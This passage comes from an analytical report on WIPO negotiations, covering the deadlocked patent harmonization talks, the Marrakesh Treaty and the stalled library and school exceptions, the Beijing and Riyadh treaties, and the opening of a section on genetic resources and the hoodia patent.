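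Pakistan proposed a compromise in which WIPO would study how the draft would affect access to technology and national capacity to innovate, and members would then decide how to negotiate. Australia supported the four-topic plan but called this compromise sensible. Pakistan was also willing to consider a short list if it included something for every group of countries, but the SCP still could not agree on a work programme.

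### The breakdown in 2006

The General Assembly tried again that autumn with a three-step procedure: an open forum on every issue, an informal SCP session to agree on a work programme, and a formal session to start on it. The forum took place in March 2006 and went well enough. The informal session from 10 to 12 April did not produce a programme, so the formal session never took place. WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization: What Happened?* (2006) quotes Ron Marchant, the British official who chaired the close, as concluding, "It is not yet the time." WIPO still describes the negotiations as on hold.

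Legal scholars had begun to question the project before it failed. In *Harmony and Diversity in Global Patent Law*, Duffy (2002) argued that countries improve patent law by experimenting with different rules, citing business-method patents and the experimental-use exception as examples. In *Harmonization Without Consensus*, Reichman and Dreyfuss (2007) called the treaty premature. They noted that developing countries had received trade concessions under TRIPS to offset the higher cost of protected products, but a patent treaty on its own offered nothing comparable.

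In early 2005, shortly before the Casablanca meeting, officials from wealthy countries met in Washington and discussed "training and other deliverables" that might win over the developing countries, a US official told Intellectual Property Watch (*"Deliverables" For Developing Nations Discussed By Hand-Picked WIPO Members*). Training is a small return for giving up control over one's patent standards. The Friends of Development wanted changes such as the disclosure requirement, but these were available only on a separate track with an uncertain outcome.

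In a later study, *WIPO's Role in Procedural and Substantive Patent Law Harmonization* (2020), Dreyfuss and Reichman concluded that substantive gains are impossible without due regard for the interests of all parties. They also asked whether recent developments might justify a new attempt.

### Harmonizing elsewhere

Developed countries also pursued harmonization outside the SCP. Intellectual Property Watch's *Consensus Slips On WIPO Patent Harmonisation Talks* (2005) reported in March that the European Union, Japan and the United States had opened their own harmonization talks. Three months later, Pakistan complained of "broad and rather unfortunate hints" that some delegations would take the four topics outside WIPO if progress was slow. The developed countries' talks continued in Group B+, which brings together Group B, the other EU states and the European Patent Office, and where no developing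 country could block a text.

Group B+ has not produced a treaty either, even though it had the short agenda it wanted and no Friends of Development among its members. This is the best evidence that developing countries were not the only obstacle in 2005. The group's members still disagreed about the grace period. The United States largely removed the problem in the 2004 footnote when it switched to a first-to-file system in 2013, under a law Congress passed in 2011, but European countries did not respond by adopting a general grace period.

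The large patent offices made more progress because they did not try to harmonize the law. In 2006 the US and Japanese offices began a pilot of the Patent Prosecution Highway, which lets an applicant whose claims one office has accepted ask another office for faster examination. The offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China have worked together as the "IP5" since 2007. Each office shares search and examination results but applies its own legal tests. Sharing results reduces duplicate work, one of the main aims of the 2004 proposal, without a treaty.

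None of this could bind countries outside the group the way TRIPS did, because the participants had no market access to offer in exchange. Trade agreements can still bind such countries. In 2018 eleven Pacific countries, including Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam, signed a trade pact that requires a twelve-month grace period, though several of them already had one.

### Studies instead of treaties

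WIPO members spent 2007 trying to agree on what the SCP should discuss. They could not, and the Assembly's chair instead recommended a report on the international patent system that would "contain no conclusions", as WIPO's *Matters Concerning the Establishment of a Work Program for the Standing Committee* (2007) records. The SCP discussed the report in June 2008, at its first formal session in three years, and drew up an open-ended list of issues. In 2009 it added patents and the environment, and patent quality management. In October 2010 it agreed on its first work programme in nearly five years.

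In February 2013, members agreed on a minimal work programme close to midnight on the last day, under threat that the committee's work would be suspended, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Patent Law Committee Cinches Agreement On Future Work* (2013). The African Group was disappointed by how little the programme contained on health.

The committee now has five fixed topics: exceptions to patent rights, the quality of patents, patents and health, confidentiality between clients and their patent advisers, and technology transfer. The list includes priorities from both sides. Developing countries care most about exceptions, health and technology transfer, while several developed countries want minimum standards on confidentiality. In November 2025 the committee discussed a reference document on exceptions for farmers and plant breeders and ordered another on private use. It also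 commissioned studies on which professionals must keep clients' secrets and on technology transfer in health and green technology, and scheduled sessions on AI in patent examination.

These papers have some use. According to Third World Network's report on the July 2026 Assembly, Nigeria based its legislative reform partly on the SCP's compilations about compulsory licensing and government use of patents. In *WIPO General Assembly 2025* (2025), Knowledge Ecology International, which often criticizes WIPO, praised the information sessions and contrasted them with the copyright committee's struggles over new rules.

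The truce depends on members not negotiating. In November 2025, some members recorded that the next session's work should "be confined to fact-finding and not lead to harmonization at this stage", and one state disagreed. WIPO does not name that state, but it was almost certainly the United States, which told the Assembly eight months later that "aligning and harmonizing patent laws" was the SCP's core mandate. In the same debate, Brazil replied that by longstanding understanding the SCP should avoid "any normative work".

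In 2026 WIPO opened a database of national patent laws at the request of member states. According to WIPO's *Standing Committee on the Law of Patents (SCP)*, it initially covered prior art, novelty, inventive step and the grace period.

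## The Marrakesh Treaty for blind readers and the stalled exceptions for libraries and schools

The SCCR's long work on copyright exceptions has led to one treaty. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 lets organisations that serve blind people copy books into braille, audio or large print without the publisher's permission, and send the copies abroad. It took three and a half years to get from its first formal proposal, in May 2009, to the decision to convene a diplomatic conference. Libraries, archives and schools have sought international rules from the same committee since 2004, but still have neither a treaty nor a decision to convene a conference.

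### How the treaty works

Turning a printed novel into braille means copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Publishers seldom made braille editions. The World Blind Union, an international federation of blind people's organisations, estimated that more than 90% of published works never came out in a format blind people could read.

Judith Sullivan's 2007 survey for WIPO found that 57 countries had a copyright exception for visually impaired people. But each exception applied only within its own country. ONCE, the Spanish organisation for blind people, could not send its large collection of braille and audio books to Latin America without legal risk. Organisations in different countries therefore spent scarce money transcribing the same titles.

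The treaty requires each party to have a copyright exception for making "accessible format copies" and to let those copies cross borders. It covers people who are blind, have a visual impairment or a reading disability such as dyslexia, or cannot hold a book or move their eyes well enough to read. An accessible format copy is one they can use about as comfortably as a sighted reader uses the original.

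"Authorized entities" do most of the copying. These are bodies, such as specialist libraries or schools, that provide education, training or reading services to blind people on a non-profit basis. Each follows its own procedures for checking that users qualify, supplying only those who do, discouraging misuse and keeping records.

Suppose ONCE, Spain's organization for the blind, transcribes a history textbook and a school for the blind in Uruguay asks for it. ONCE can send the file without the publisher's permission in either country, unless it has reasonable grounds to know that people who don't qualify will use it. Uruguay must let the school import it. If the textbook was an e-book with a digital lock, a country that forbids breaking such locks must make sure the ban does not stop the transcription.

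The treaty entered into force on 30 September 2016. It has about 100 contracting parties, which cover more than 120 countries because the European Union joined as a single party. *The Marrakesh Treaty* (Hackett, 2026) marked ten years since the treaty took effect by describing how libraries in three countries have used it.

### From a 2008 draft to the conference

The World Blind Union drafted a treaty in 2008 with help from Knowledge Ecology International, and Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay brought it to the SCCR in May 2009. Knowledge Ecology International's *SCCR 34 Discussions on Limitations and Exceptions for people with other disabilities* (2017) quotes from an article of that first draft, which would also have covered people with other disabilities.

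The United States and the European Union did not want a binding treaty, but in December 2009 the US delegation told the SCCR that it did not share the view that any international agreement on exceptions would weaken copyright. By June 2010 the committee had four competing texts: the blind union's treaty, a nonbinding US instrument on importing and exporting accessible copies, an EU proposal for a joint recommendation, and an African Group treaty that also covered schools, libraries and archives.

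That November the committee agreed to start with blind readers and leave libraries and schools for later sessions. EIFL (2014) told the SCCR that it was present on the session's last evening, when delegations left people with other disabilities, such as deaf people, out of the treaty talks. The narrower subject was easier to settle. In June 2011 the United States, the EU, Brazil and several other countries proposed a common text, but they had not yet agreed whether it would be binding.

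The EU changed its position under pressure from its parliament, which called for a binding treaty in February 2012. EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate one that November. The United States accepted a treaty at about the same time, shortly after its presidential election. In December 2012 an extraordinary session of the General Assembly convened the conference, and Morocco hosted it in Marrakesh from 17 to 28 June 2013. Delegations adopted the treaty by consensus on 27 June, and 51 countries signed it the next day.

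The European Union and the United States took much longer to join. EU institutions and member governments disputed who had the authority to ratify until the EU's top court ruled in 2017. The EU joined in 2018, and the United States joined in 2019.

### What publishers and film studios feared

For most of the talks, publishers' associations argued that licences could deliver accessible books faster than a treaty. WIPO ran a project in which publishers and blind people's organisations exchanged files by agreement. The World Blind Union suspended its participation in February 2011 because it did not want governments to treat the project as a substitute for law.

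Publishers stood to lose little money from braille. They worried more that digital files would leak once they crossed borders, and that a treaty requiring one exception would make others harder to refuse. They had good grounds for the second worry because the African Group's own draft already covered schools and libraries, and the committee had scheduled both subjects.

Film studios had even less at stake in books, but the Motion Picture Association of America lobbied hard over the wording. It wanted the treaty to exclude films, strictly limit exceptions, and include nothing that would spread the American doctrine of fair use, which lets courts excuse some unlicensed copying. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US group whose members include large industrial companies, also objected because it feared the treaty would become a model for exceptions to patents.

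By 2013, few of these groups were willing to oppose blind readers outright. That spring, the film association and the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, issued a joint statement supporting a treaty limited to access for blind people. From then on, the industry focused mainly on the treaty's terms.

### The terms that closed the deal

| Issue | Rights holders' aim | The treaty |
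|---|---|---|
| Works covered | No films | Text, musical notation and related illustrations, including audiobooks |
| Three-step test | Apply it to every copy that crosses a border | Existing duties continue; countries outside them face limits on sending copies abroad |
| Commercial availability | No copying or export where an accessible edition is on sale | Optional condition at home, none for exports |
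| Payment | Keep it possible | Each country decides |

The three-step test is the general limit on copyright exceptions in the main international treaties. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The World Blind Union feared that repeating the test in the Marrakesh Treaty would make small libraries nervous about using the treaty, while rights holders feared that leaving it out would suggest that some exceptions were exempt from it.

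The final text restates countries' existing duties under other treaties. A country that has not accepted the test for distribution can receive copies, but its organisations cannot send them abroad. Fair use survived in a modest form, because countries may meet their obligations through court rulings on fair uses that benefit blind readers.

The dispute over commercial availability mattered more in practice. The EU wanted organisations to check whether an accessible edition was already on sale before they made or sent a copy. A librarian in Madrid sending a copy to Montevideo would have had to find out whether the book was on sale there in the right format and at a reasonable price. The EU gave up the condition for exports, and a country that wants to apply it at home must notify WIPO.

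### Libraries and schools after 2012

Chile first raised the subject of exceptions, and in 2005 the committee approved Chile's plan for an agreement on them. *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48* (2026), a briefing from the Centre on Knowledge Governance, quotes the plan's description of these as exceptions that should exist "as a minimum in all national legislations".

National laws differed a great deal. Kenneth Crews, an American copyright lawyer, surveyed them for the committee and found in 2015 that 32 of 188 countries had no exception for libraries.

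The 2012 mandate gave the SCCR until mid-2014 to recommend an instrument for libraries and archives, and until mid-2015 to recommend one for education and people with other disabilities. The committee missed both deadlines. States submitted many textual proposals between 2012 and 2018, and in December 2015 the chair, Martín Moscoso of Peru, drew up a chart to organise the discussion on libraries, the subject that had advanced furthest.

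The committee then stopped working on texts and turned in 2018 to "action plans", which in practice meant studies, seminars and conferences. WIPO suspended all norm-setting during the pandemic. In 2022 the African Group proposed a new plan. *A look forward to WIPO SCCR/42*, from the international library federation IFLA, called the plan pragmatic and urged states to support it.

In March 2023 the committee adopted a work programme that includes drafting "objectives, principles, and options". That wording was closer to the American approach than to the African Group's. The United States had submitted papers of objectives and principles on libraries and on education a decade earlier, while the African Group wanted the text of an instrument.

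### Toolkits instead of rules

While states disagreed about texts, WIPO's staff commissioned toolkits. Four experts, including Crews, wrote the one on access, which was finished in 2026. According to the International Publishers Association, the experts described it to the committee as non-prescriptive and non-normative, meaning it sets no rules.

Publishers criticised the guide anyway. In the two statements that make up *2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026), STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, asked for more on exclusive rights and the advantages of licensing. It also objected to the idea that copyright is an obstacle to overcome. Since even a non-binding guide drew these objections, a joint recommendation will probably draw stronger ones.

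Third World Network reports that Sylvie Forbin told the July 2026 Assembly that "the toolkit-based approach has prevailed", and that Iran replied that toolkits "do not discharge the mandate this Assembly assigned". The text of the mandate supports Iran, because it refers to a legal instrument. A toolkit can help a ministry draft a law, but it cannot authorise a library in one country to send a copy to another. The World Blind Union refused a similar substitute in 2011 and got its treaty two years later. Libraries have not been able to make an equivalent threat, because their absence from a toolkit project would embarrass nobody.

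### The four papers of December 2025

The SCCR had four texts at its December 2025 session, as it had in 2010. The briefing for the following session compares what they cover.

| Subject | United States (two papers) | Chair and vice-chair | African Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation, and access to preserved works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research and education, including online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
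| Protection for users who rely on an exception in good faith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accessible copies for people with disabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses across borders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digital locks | No | Yes | Yes |
| How to interpret the three-step test | No | No | Yes |

The briefing reports a high level of agreement in the first three rows, but the agreement is much more on subjects than on rules. According to *WIPO SCCR 47 Ends with Some Progress After Another Late Night*, many of the American principles explain why libraries and schools are valuable without any direct connection to copyright. The chair's text allows exceptions "under appropriate conditions" but doesn't specify the conditions. The African draft sets the limits of each exception and uses tests already familiar from copyright law, such as fair practice.

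The chair's text also makes a concession to opponents of a treaty. Its opening passages, which WIPO published in November 2025, state that existing treaties let countries adopt exceptions "well-adapted to their respective systems". Publishers make the same point when they argue that no new instrument is necessary.

Delegations could not agree on which paper to start from. GRULAC and the Central European and Baltic group preferred the chair's paper, while Iran and Russia supported the African Group's. Brazil, Argentina and Chile suggested beginning with preservation, which Brazil called the least contentious subject. The United States asked the committee to consider the US paper on libraries as one of the instruments under the work programme.

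The American delegation also challenged the mandate itself. It argued that the SCCR had recommended in 2012 that it continue its own discussions, and that the Assembly's report contains no words such as "shall continue" ordering it to do so. This is a fair reading of how the mandate came about. But the summary of the same session records that the committee would continue "in line with the 2012 Mandate", so the challenge has had no formal effect so far.

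The African Group has been inconsistent about whether it wants a binding instrument. In December, Cameroon said on its behalf that the draft was "neither binding nor nonbinding", and the group's coordinator repeated in May that it was flexible on form. Yet according to Third World Network, the instrument that the group tied to the broadcasting treaty at the same session was binding. This matters because the EU refuses to discuss a binding instrument.

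### The chair's paper

In May 2026 the committee asked its chair, Péter Lábody of Hungary, to write a paper on exceptions for preservation, people with other disabilities, and education. WIPO's lawyer also briefed delegations on the kinds of legal instrument they could adopt.

*WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*, an article on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, called the decision the start of the first text-based work in nearly a decade. It repeats much of the Centre on Knowledge Governance's account word for word, so the two are not independent. WIPO's official summary is more cautious. It calls the paper an "informal document" meant to help find "convergences" and does not mention negotiations on a text. Two months later, the United States told the Assembly that it "opposes any text-based discussions" on exceptions.

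The paper was due for the session that ended on 4 December 2026. As with broadcasting, no account of the outcome appears to have come out by the next day.

### The argument over binding rules

Publishers mainly argue that countries are already free to write the exceptions they need. Gvantsa Jobava, president of the International Publishers Association, told the May session that the existing framework is flexible enough, and Group B, Japan and the EU agree. The federation of licensing bodies, which collect copying fees for authors and publishers, told the July Assembly that licensing was "one of the most effective enablers of access".

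Mzukisi Qobo, the South African ambassador who coordinates the African Group, answered this argument at a library event in May. He said that when African countries try to match American or European exceptions, others accuse them of undermining international norms. In 2019, for example, the United States opened a review of South Africa's trade preferences after American copyright industries complained about a bill that would introduce fair use and broader exceptions for education. A government could cite an international text, even a nonbinding one, in reply to such complaints.

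The effect of wider exceptions on publishers' income is harder to judge. The Centre on Knowledge Governance, which campaigns for exceptions, cites research finding that they have a negligible effect on sales or even enlarge the market. That may be true of exceptions for quotation or preservation, but it is less convincing for schools that copy textbooks, because schoolbooks make up most of the publishing trade in many African countries.

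Publishers have made these local businesses central to their lobbying. The International Publishers Association planned to bring publishers from nine countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Egypt, and to hold an event on copyright in Africa and Latin America, according to its *Looking ahead to SCCR 48 at WIPO* (2026). At the July Assembly, the International Authors Forum quoted a South African author who said that African authors did not support broader exceptions. That statement challenges the African Group's claim to speak for the continent's interests, although it is only one author's view.

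### What made the difference

The Marrakesh Treaty has a clearly defined group of beneficiaries, and an authorized entity can check whether a reader qualifies. This made it easier for publishers to believe that copies would stay within the group. An exception for education, by contrast, covers every pupil and teacher in a country.

The exclusion of deaf people suggests that having a clearly defined group of beneficiaries was not enough to win an exception. Deaf people are also identifiable and have as strong a moral claim as blind readers, yet delegations dropped them in 2010 and have agreed on nothing for them since. The most likely reason is that deaf people need captions and sign language on films and television, which would have brought the studios' main products into the treaty. EIFL and Knowledge Ecology International both regretted the exclusion, but neither offers direct proof of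 why it happened.

Moral clarity also helped by making open opposition embarrassing, and Stevie Wonder, who addressed WIPO's member states in 2010, kept the talks in the news. But sympathy for blind readers was just as strong in 2009, when the EU and the United States were resisting a treaty. It worked once campaigners used it to press particular governments, above all through the European Parliament.

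Cost to publishers fits the evidence better. They had largely ignored the market for accessible editions, and many rich countries already had a domestic exception, so the treaty changed little for publishers there. Exceptions for schools affect a product that publishers sell every year. Exceptions for preservation cost them much less, which is presumably why Brazil wanted to start there and why all four papers include preservation.

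Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, because states have not agreed on preservation either. No country could solve the blind readers' problem alone, since Spain could not legalise imports into Uruguay. But a government that wants its libraries to copy decaying books can change its own law. The case for a treaty is therefore weaker for preservation than for uses that cross borders, such as online courses with students in several countries. The American papers leave out these cross-border uses.

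Morocco's offer to host gave the conference a place and a date, and delegates do not like to leave without a treaty when the world's press is watching. But there was no conference to host until the EU and the United States had accepted a binding text. An offer to host a conference on library exceptions would not change the positions that are preventing one.

Fear of setting a precedent affected both negotiations, so it cannot by itself explain why only one produced a treaty. In 2013 negotiators could contain that fear by keeping films out of the Marrakesh Treaty and restating the three-step test. For libraries and schools, the proposed exceptions are themselves the feared precedent. The order of work agreed in 2010 probably hurt libraries and schools further, because it took blind readers, the most sympathetic group, out of the African Group's package. Once blind readers had their treaty,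 rich countries could refuse the rest at much less political risk, and the African Group turned to the broadcasting treaty for leverage.

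## Two treaties revived after failure: performers and industrial designs

WIPO members have twice finished a treaty after a long deadlock. A conference on a treaty covering the rights of film and television performers failed in 2000, and states adopted the treaty in Beijing in 2012. Negotiators had largely drafted a treaty on design applications by the early 2010s, but states adopted it only in November 2024, in Riyadh. Both deals relied on optional clauses, which let each country decide whether to apply a disputed rule.

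### One article short in 2000

The Rome Convention of 1961 gives performers some international rights, but they lose those rights once they agree to appear in a film. In 1996 WIPO members updated the rules for musicians on sound recordings and again left out screen performers.

Delegates from more than 120 countries met in Geneva from 7 to 20 December 2000 to fill the gap. They provisionally agreed on 19 of 20 articles, including those on performers' rights over copying, distribution and rental (WIPO, 2000). The agreed articles also covered moral rights, which let performers demand to be named and object to distortions that harm their reputation. The delegates could not agree on Article 12, which dealt with how performers' rights pass to the producer.

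A film has many performers, often from several countries. If each has an exclusive right to authorise copies, one of them could in principle block the film's release. The draft WIPO prepared for the conference offered four options for handling this.

| Option | Rule | Effect for producers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| E | Every country presumes that performers who agree to be filmed have transferred their rights, unless a written contract provides otherwise | The same transfer rule everywhere |
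| F | Performers keep their rights, but every country presumes that the producer may exercise them | Nearly the same certainty |
| G | The law of the country most closely connected with the film, usually the producer's, governs any transfer | One known law for each film, but different laws for different films |
| H | No provision | Each country's law as it stands |

The United States told the conference that settling the transfer question would be "critical to the success of the whole undertaking", according to WIPO's *Summary Minutes (Plenary)* (2002). India supported the American position. EIFL's *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* attributes the American demand to the major film producers. The European Community wanted no transfer provision, arguing that the treaty was meant to protect performers. Norway also found automatic transfer hard to support.

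The African Group proposed option G as a compromise, and Canada thought it was a good starting point. It would have required a European country to accept an American studio's ownership of an actor's rights if American law recognised it. At the close of the talks, the European delegate described the unresolved issue as one of "the law applicable to the rights of performers", so the talks had probably moved toward something like option G before they failed.

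The order of work may have made agreement harder. Jukka Liedes of Finland, who chaired the main committee, put Article 12 in the fifth of six batches. WIPO's *Summary Minutes (Main Committee I)* (2002) record an American delegate asking whether it was wise to leave the difficult issues until the end. On the last day the plenary broke off for one more attempt at agreement, which failed. A few more days would probably not have been enough, since governments took another decade to settle the article.

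### The clause that settled the transfer dispute

The conference recommended that member states reconvene it, but they did not agree to do so until September 2011. In the U.S. Senate's *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* (2016), the State Department traces the breakthrough to 2010, when the United States, with support from film studios and performers' representatives, drafted wording that would allow countries to have a transfer rule without requiring one. *In Boost To Multilateral System And WIPO, Audiovisual Treaty Set For 2012* (New, 2011) reports that the main deal was among the United States, India and Mexico, all of which have strong film and television industries.

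Under the final Article 12, once a performer has agreed to be recorded, a country "may provide" that the exclusive rights are "owned or exercised by or transferred to the producer", unless a contract provides otherwise. "Owned" fits the American rule on works made for hire, under which the producer can be the copyright owner from the start. "Exercised" corresponds to option F and "transferred" to option E. A country need not adopt any of these rules. It may also require written, signed consent, or let performers keep a right to royalties after the transfer.

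In practice this is close to option H. WIPO noted in 2000 that a treaty with no provision would leave each country free to adopt a transfer rule. But Article 12 removes a doubt raised at the conference, where a video producers' federation warned that silence could undo existing national rules, presumably because courts might read the new rights as overriding them.

States could therefore have reached much the same compromise in 2000 if the United States had accepted it. The United States most likely accepted it later because the studios supported it in 2010. Studios can obtain actors' rights through written contracts, so a treaty that left those contracts intact posed little threat to them.

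Negotiators also avoided reopening what they had settled. In 2000 Liedes told the committee that everything would remain open until delegates decided the whole text. In 2011 member states treated the coming conference as a resumption of the old one and left the 19 agreed articles alone. They planned to add interpretive statements on three articles and a preamble reference to WIPO's Development Agenda, the 2007 recommendations on making its work serve poorer countries.

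China, Mexico and Morocco offered to host the treaty negotiations, and a preparatory committee accepted China's offer, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO To Negotiate Audiovisual Treaty In Beijing In Summer 2012* (2011). States adopted the Beijing Treaty on 24 June 2012. An official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Lauded For New Beijing Treaty On Audiovisual Performances* (2012) called it "the first multilateral treaty on substantive IP since 1996". The treaty needed 30 ratifications and entered into force on 28 April 2020, more than 19 years after the failed conference.

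### What the Beijing compromise cost

Producers did not get a common international rule. According to the notes of 2000, an optional presumption "cannot place producers in a fully secure position internationally". Suppose a Los Angeles studio hires an Indonesian actor for a series. American law may treat the studio as the owner of the actor's rights, but another country may have no transfer rule and may not recognise the American one. In that country, the studio would depend on its contract with the actor.

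Performers arguably gave up more. A country can give all of a performer's exclusive economic rights in a film to the producer once the performer agrees to be recorded, and it need not guarantee the performer royalties. Article 11 also lets a country opt out, partly or entirely, of the right over broadcasting recorded performances. The US government planned to do this for some cable and satellite retransmissions.

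Moral rights are harder for countries to weaken, because performers keep them after a transfer. But an agreed statement in WIPO's text of the treaty allows editing, dubbing and other changes that are normal in an authorised use.

The treaty still helps actors in countries that had no rules protecting them. A source told New that it was unlikely to have much effect in the United States and Europe, which already had similar protection. Von Lewinski's *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* (2020) notes that countries can decide how, "if at all", to regulate the transfer of performers' rights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Beijing Treaty* (2021) reports that this question is still in dispute.

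The optional clause made it possible to adopt a treaty, but the two parties whose disagreement had prevented one, the United States and the European Union, do not appear to have joined it, although President Obama sent it to the Senate in February 2016.

### Common paperwork for designs

An industrial design is the appearance of a product, such as the shape of a chair or the pattern on a fabric. A designer who seeks protection in several countries must meet each registration office's requirements. WIPO's *Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2024) limits what the offices may demand.

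Article 4 limits what an office may require in an application to a closed list, which includes the applicant's name, a picture of the design and the product it is for. Other articles set the requirements for a filing date, let designers keep a design unpublished for a time, and help applicants who miss a deadline. The treaty also restricts demands for notarised signatures and certified translations.

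Article 2 leaves substantive design law to each country, but the treaty gives designers a twelve-month grace period, which affects whether a design counts as new. A similar proposal for patents divided Europe and the United States for decades. The European Union already had a twelve-month grace period for designs, which probably made the rule much easier to accept.

### The disclosure dispute

By the early 2010s the SCT, WIPO's committee on trademarks and designs, had a nearly complete treaty text. African and other developing countries wanted it to include an article on technical assistance, meaning help with new laws, staff training and computer systems. Some developed countries preferred a separate resolution outside the treaty.

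In 2014 the African Group also proposed letting each country require applicants to disclose the origin or source of traditional cultural expressions, traditional knowledge, or biological or genetic resources used in a design. Traditional cultural expressions include songs, symbols and textile patterns that a community has handed down.

The closed list made the subject relevant to a treaty about paperwork. Unless the list was extended, a country that joined the treaty could not ask designers where a traditional pattern came from. The African Group was therefore defending a power that countries would otherwise have lost by joining.

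Its proposal would have let each country decide whether to adopt the requirement, but the United States and other developed countries still opposed it. They argued that the origin of such material had little to do with registering a design. They probably also feared a precedent for patents, since the IGC, WIPO's committee on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, was debating a similar requirement. Their own designers would also have had to meet the requirement in any country that adopted it.

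The encyclopedia article *Design Law Treaty* reports that Socorro Flores Liera, the Mexican ambassador acting as facilitator, proposed a compromise in 2019. It did not end the dispute, but in July 2022 the General Assembly decided to convene conferences on both designs and genetic resources. Delegates at the design conference still had to settle the wording.

Article 4(2) of the final treaty lets a country ask for information "of which the applicant is aware" that is relevant to whether the design can be registered. The article explicitly includes information on traditional cultural expressions and traditional knowledge. The provision is narrower than the African Group's proposal, which would have covered the source of any such material used in the design.

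Suppose a designer in Milan bases a fabric on a Ghanaian weaving pattern, colours it with dye from a West African plant, and applies to register the design in Ghana. If Ghana joins the treaty and its law permits, its office can ask her about the older pattern, because that pattern may show that her design is not new. The office probably could not ask where the plant came from, because the plant's origin does not affect whether she can register the design. Under the African Group's wording, it could have asked about both.

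The African Group dropped its demands for a general duty to disclose sources and an explicit mention of genetic resources. Its opponents accepted a mention of traditional knowledge in a treaty on formalities, which some of them had resisted for years. They lost little in practice, because the clause is optional for countries and covers only what an applicant knows.

Developing countries got their article on technical assistance. Article 24 provides for help that is "development-oriented, demand-driven, transparent". It "requests" WIPO to finance this help, subject to the organisation's financial rules, but does not oblige rich countries to pay. Countries may reduce fees for applicants but are not required to.

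States dropped one of the more substantial proposals, a rule on how long protection should last, because they could not agree on either of two draft versions. According to IPwars' *A Designs Law Treaty* (2024), one version would have required at least 15 years, while the other would have let countries choose between 15 years and the ten that TRIPS already requires.

### Ratifications so far

States adopted the Riyadh Design Law Treaty on 22 November 2024, after an effort that WIPO Director General Daren Tang dated back 20 years (WIPO, 2024). It will enter into force three months after 15 states or intergovernmental organisations have joined. Four had joined by August 2026, according to Petosevic's *Georgia Accedes to Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2026). The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Riyadh Design Law Treaty*, still listed only those four in late November.

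| Party | Joined |
|---|---|
| Albania | 13 March 2026 |
| El Salvador | 7 July 2026 |
| Georgia | 8 July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 July 2026 |

Although it hosted the conference, Saudi Arabia used one of the treaty's exemptions when it joined. Under its declaration, which WIPO published with its notice of the ratification, foreign applicants without a base in the country still cannot file for themselves, even to secure a filing date.

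The treaty had 28 signatories in March 2026 (WIPO, 2026). They include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and 12 African states, but not the United States, the European Union, China, Japan or India. Those five can still join, but until they do, the treaty will not simplify filing in the largest markets. No African state has ratified it yet, although the African Group negotiated both main concessions.

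### The quicker treaty on trademarks

The Singapore Treaty on the Law of Trademarks also deals with formalities. It standardises applications to register brands and requests to record licences, and covers newer kinds of marks, such as holograms. States adopted it in March 2006 after a few years of committee work, and it entered into force in March 2009.

Negotiators in Singapore had an easier task because they were revising a 1994 treaty on the same subject. They put technical assistance in a resolution alongside the treaty, and developing countries accepted this. When the same question came up in the design talks several years later, developing countries no longer considered a resolution enough.

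Traditional knowledge can matter for trademarks too, for example when a company registers an indigenous community's name or symbol. But in 2006 the IGC was only about five years old, and states could still expect it to deal with the problem. By 2014 it had worked for over a decade without producing a treaty, and the African Group could withhold its agreement to the design treaty. A formalities treaty may therefore be easy to conclude only while no group needs it as leverage.

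### How far the same methods could work again

The design treaty also benefited from the genetic resources treaty, which states adopted in May 2024, six months before the Riyadh conference. That treaty contains a disclosure requirement for patents. The African Group therefore no longer needed the design treaty to establish the principle of disclosure, and opponents of disclosure had less reason to fear setting a precedent. The Beijing Treaty got no similar help from another treaty. The same committee was also discussing access for blind readers, but reports of the 2011 deal do not describe the two negotiations as linked.

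States had settled Article 12 before they chose a host, and they could have met in Geneva, so China's offer to host cannot explain the agreement on performers. The deadline probably mattered more in Riyadh, where delegates arrived with real disagreements. Saudi Arabia had an interest in a treaty named after its capital, and the head of its intellectual property authority presided over the conference, but no direct evidence shows that this changed any delegation's position.

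Not reopening settled articles helped in Beijing because only one major question remained. The same approach would help the broadcasting treaty less, because states still disagree about its main rights.

An optional clause is most likely to end a deadlock when the states that decline to use it can tolerate its effects on their own citizens and companies abroad. The opt-out in the broadcasting draft has not won over the United States, probably because it would not protect American film producers abroad. American studios faced a similar risk with performers' rights, but they could reduce it through their contracts with actors. Opponents of the African Group's optional disclosure clause accepted it only after negotiators narrowed it.

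## The genetic resources treaty and the unfinished talks on traditional knowledge

WIPO members adopted the genetic resources treaty by consensus on 24 May 2024, nearly 24 years after they set up the IGC. It is the committee's only treaty so far. Genetic resources are plants, animals, microbes and other biological material that people value for their genes. Traditional knowledge is what Indigenous peoples and local communities know and pass on, such as which plant treats a fever. The treaty covers that knowledge only where it relates to a genetic resource.

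The fullest account of the negotiations is Ian Goss's *25 Years in the Making* (2025). Goss led Australia's delegation, chaired the IGC from 2016 to 2022, wrote the draft that became the treaty, and then attended the final conference as an expert for the African Union. He acknowledges that others may remember events differently.

### The hoodia patent

San hunters in southern Africa have long chewed hoodia, a cactus-like plant, to hold off hunger. In the 1990s South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state body, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without asking the San. It licensed them to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in Pfizer. After journalists and campaigners exposed the deal in 2001, the council negotiated with San representatives, and in 2003 it agreed to pay them 8% of the milestone payments and 6% of the royalties it received.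 The licensees never brought a product to market, so the San received little.

Developing countries call this biopiracy. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each country's authority over its genetic resources and expects users to obtain consent and share the benefits. But a patent office normally has no reason to check whether users have done so. The problem also arises within developing countries, as when one country's own research council filed the hoodia patent.

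### What an applicant must disclose

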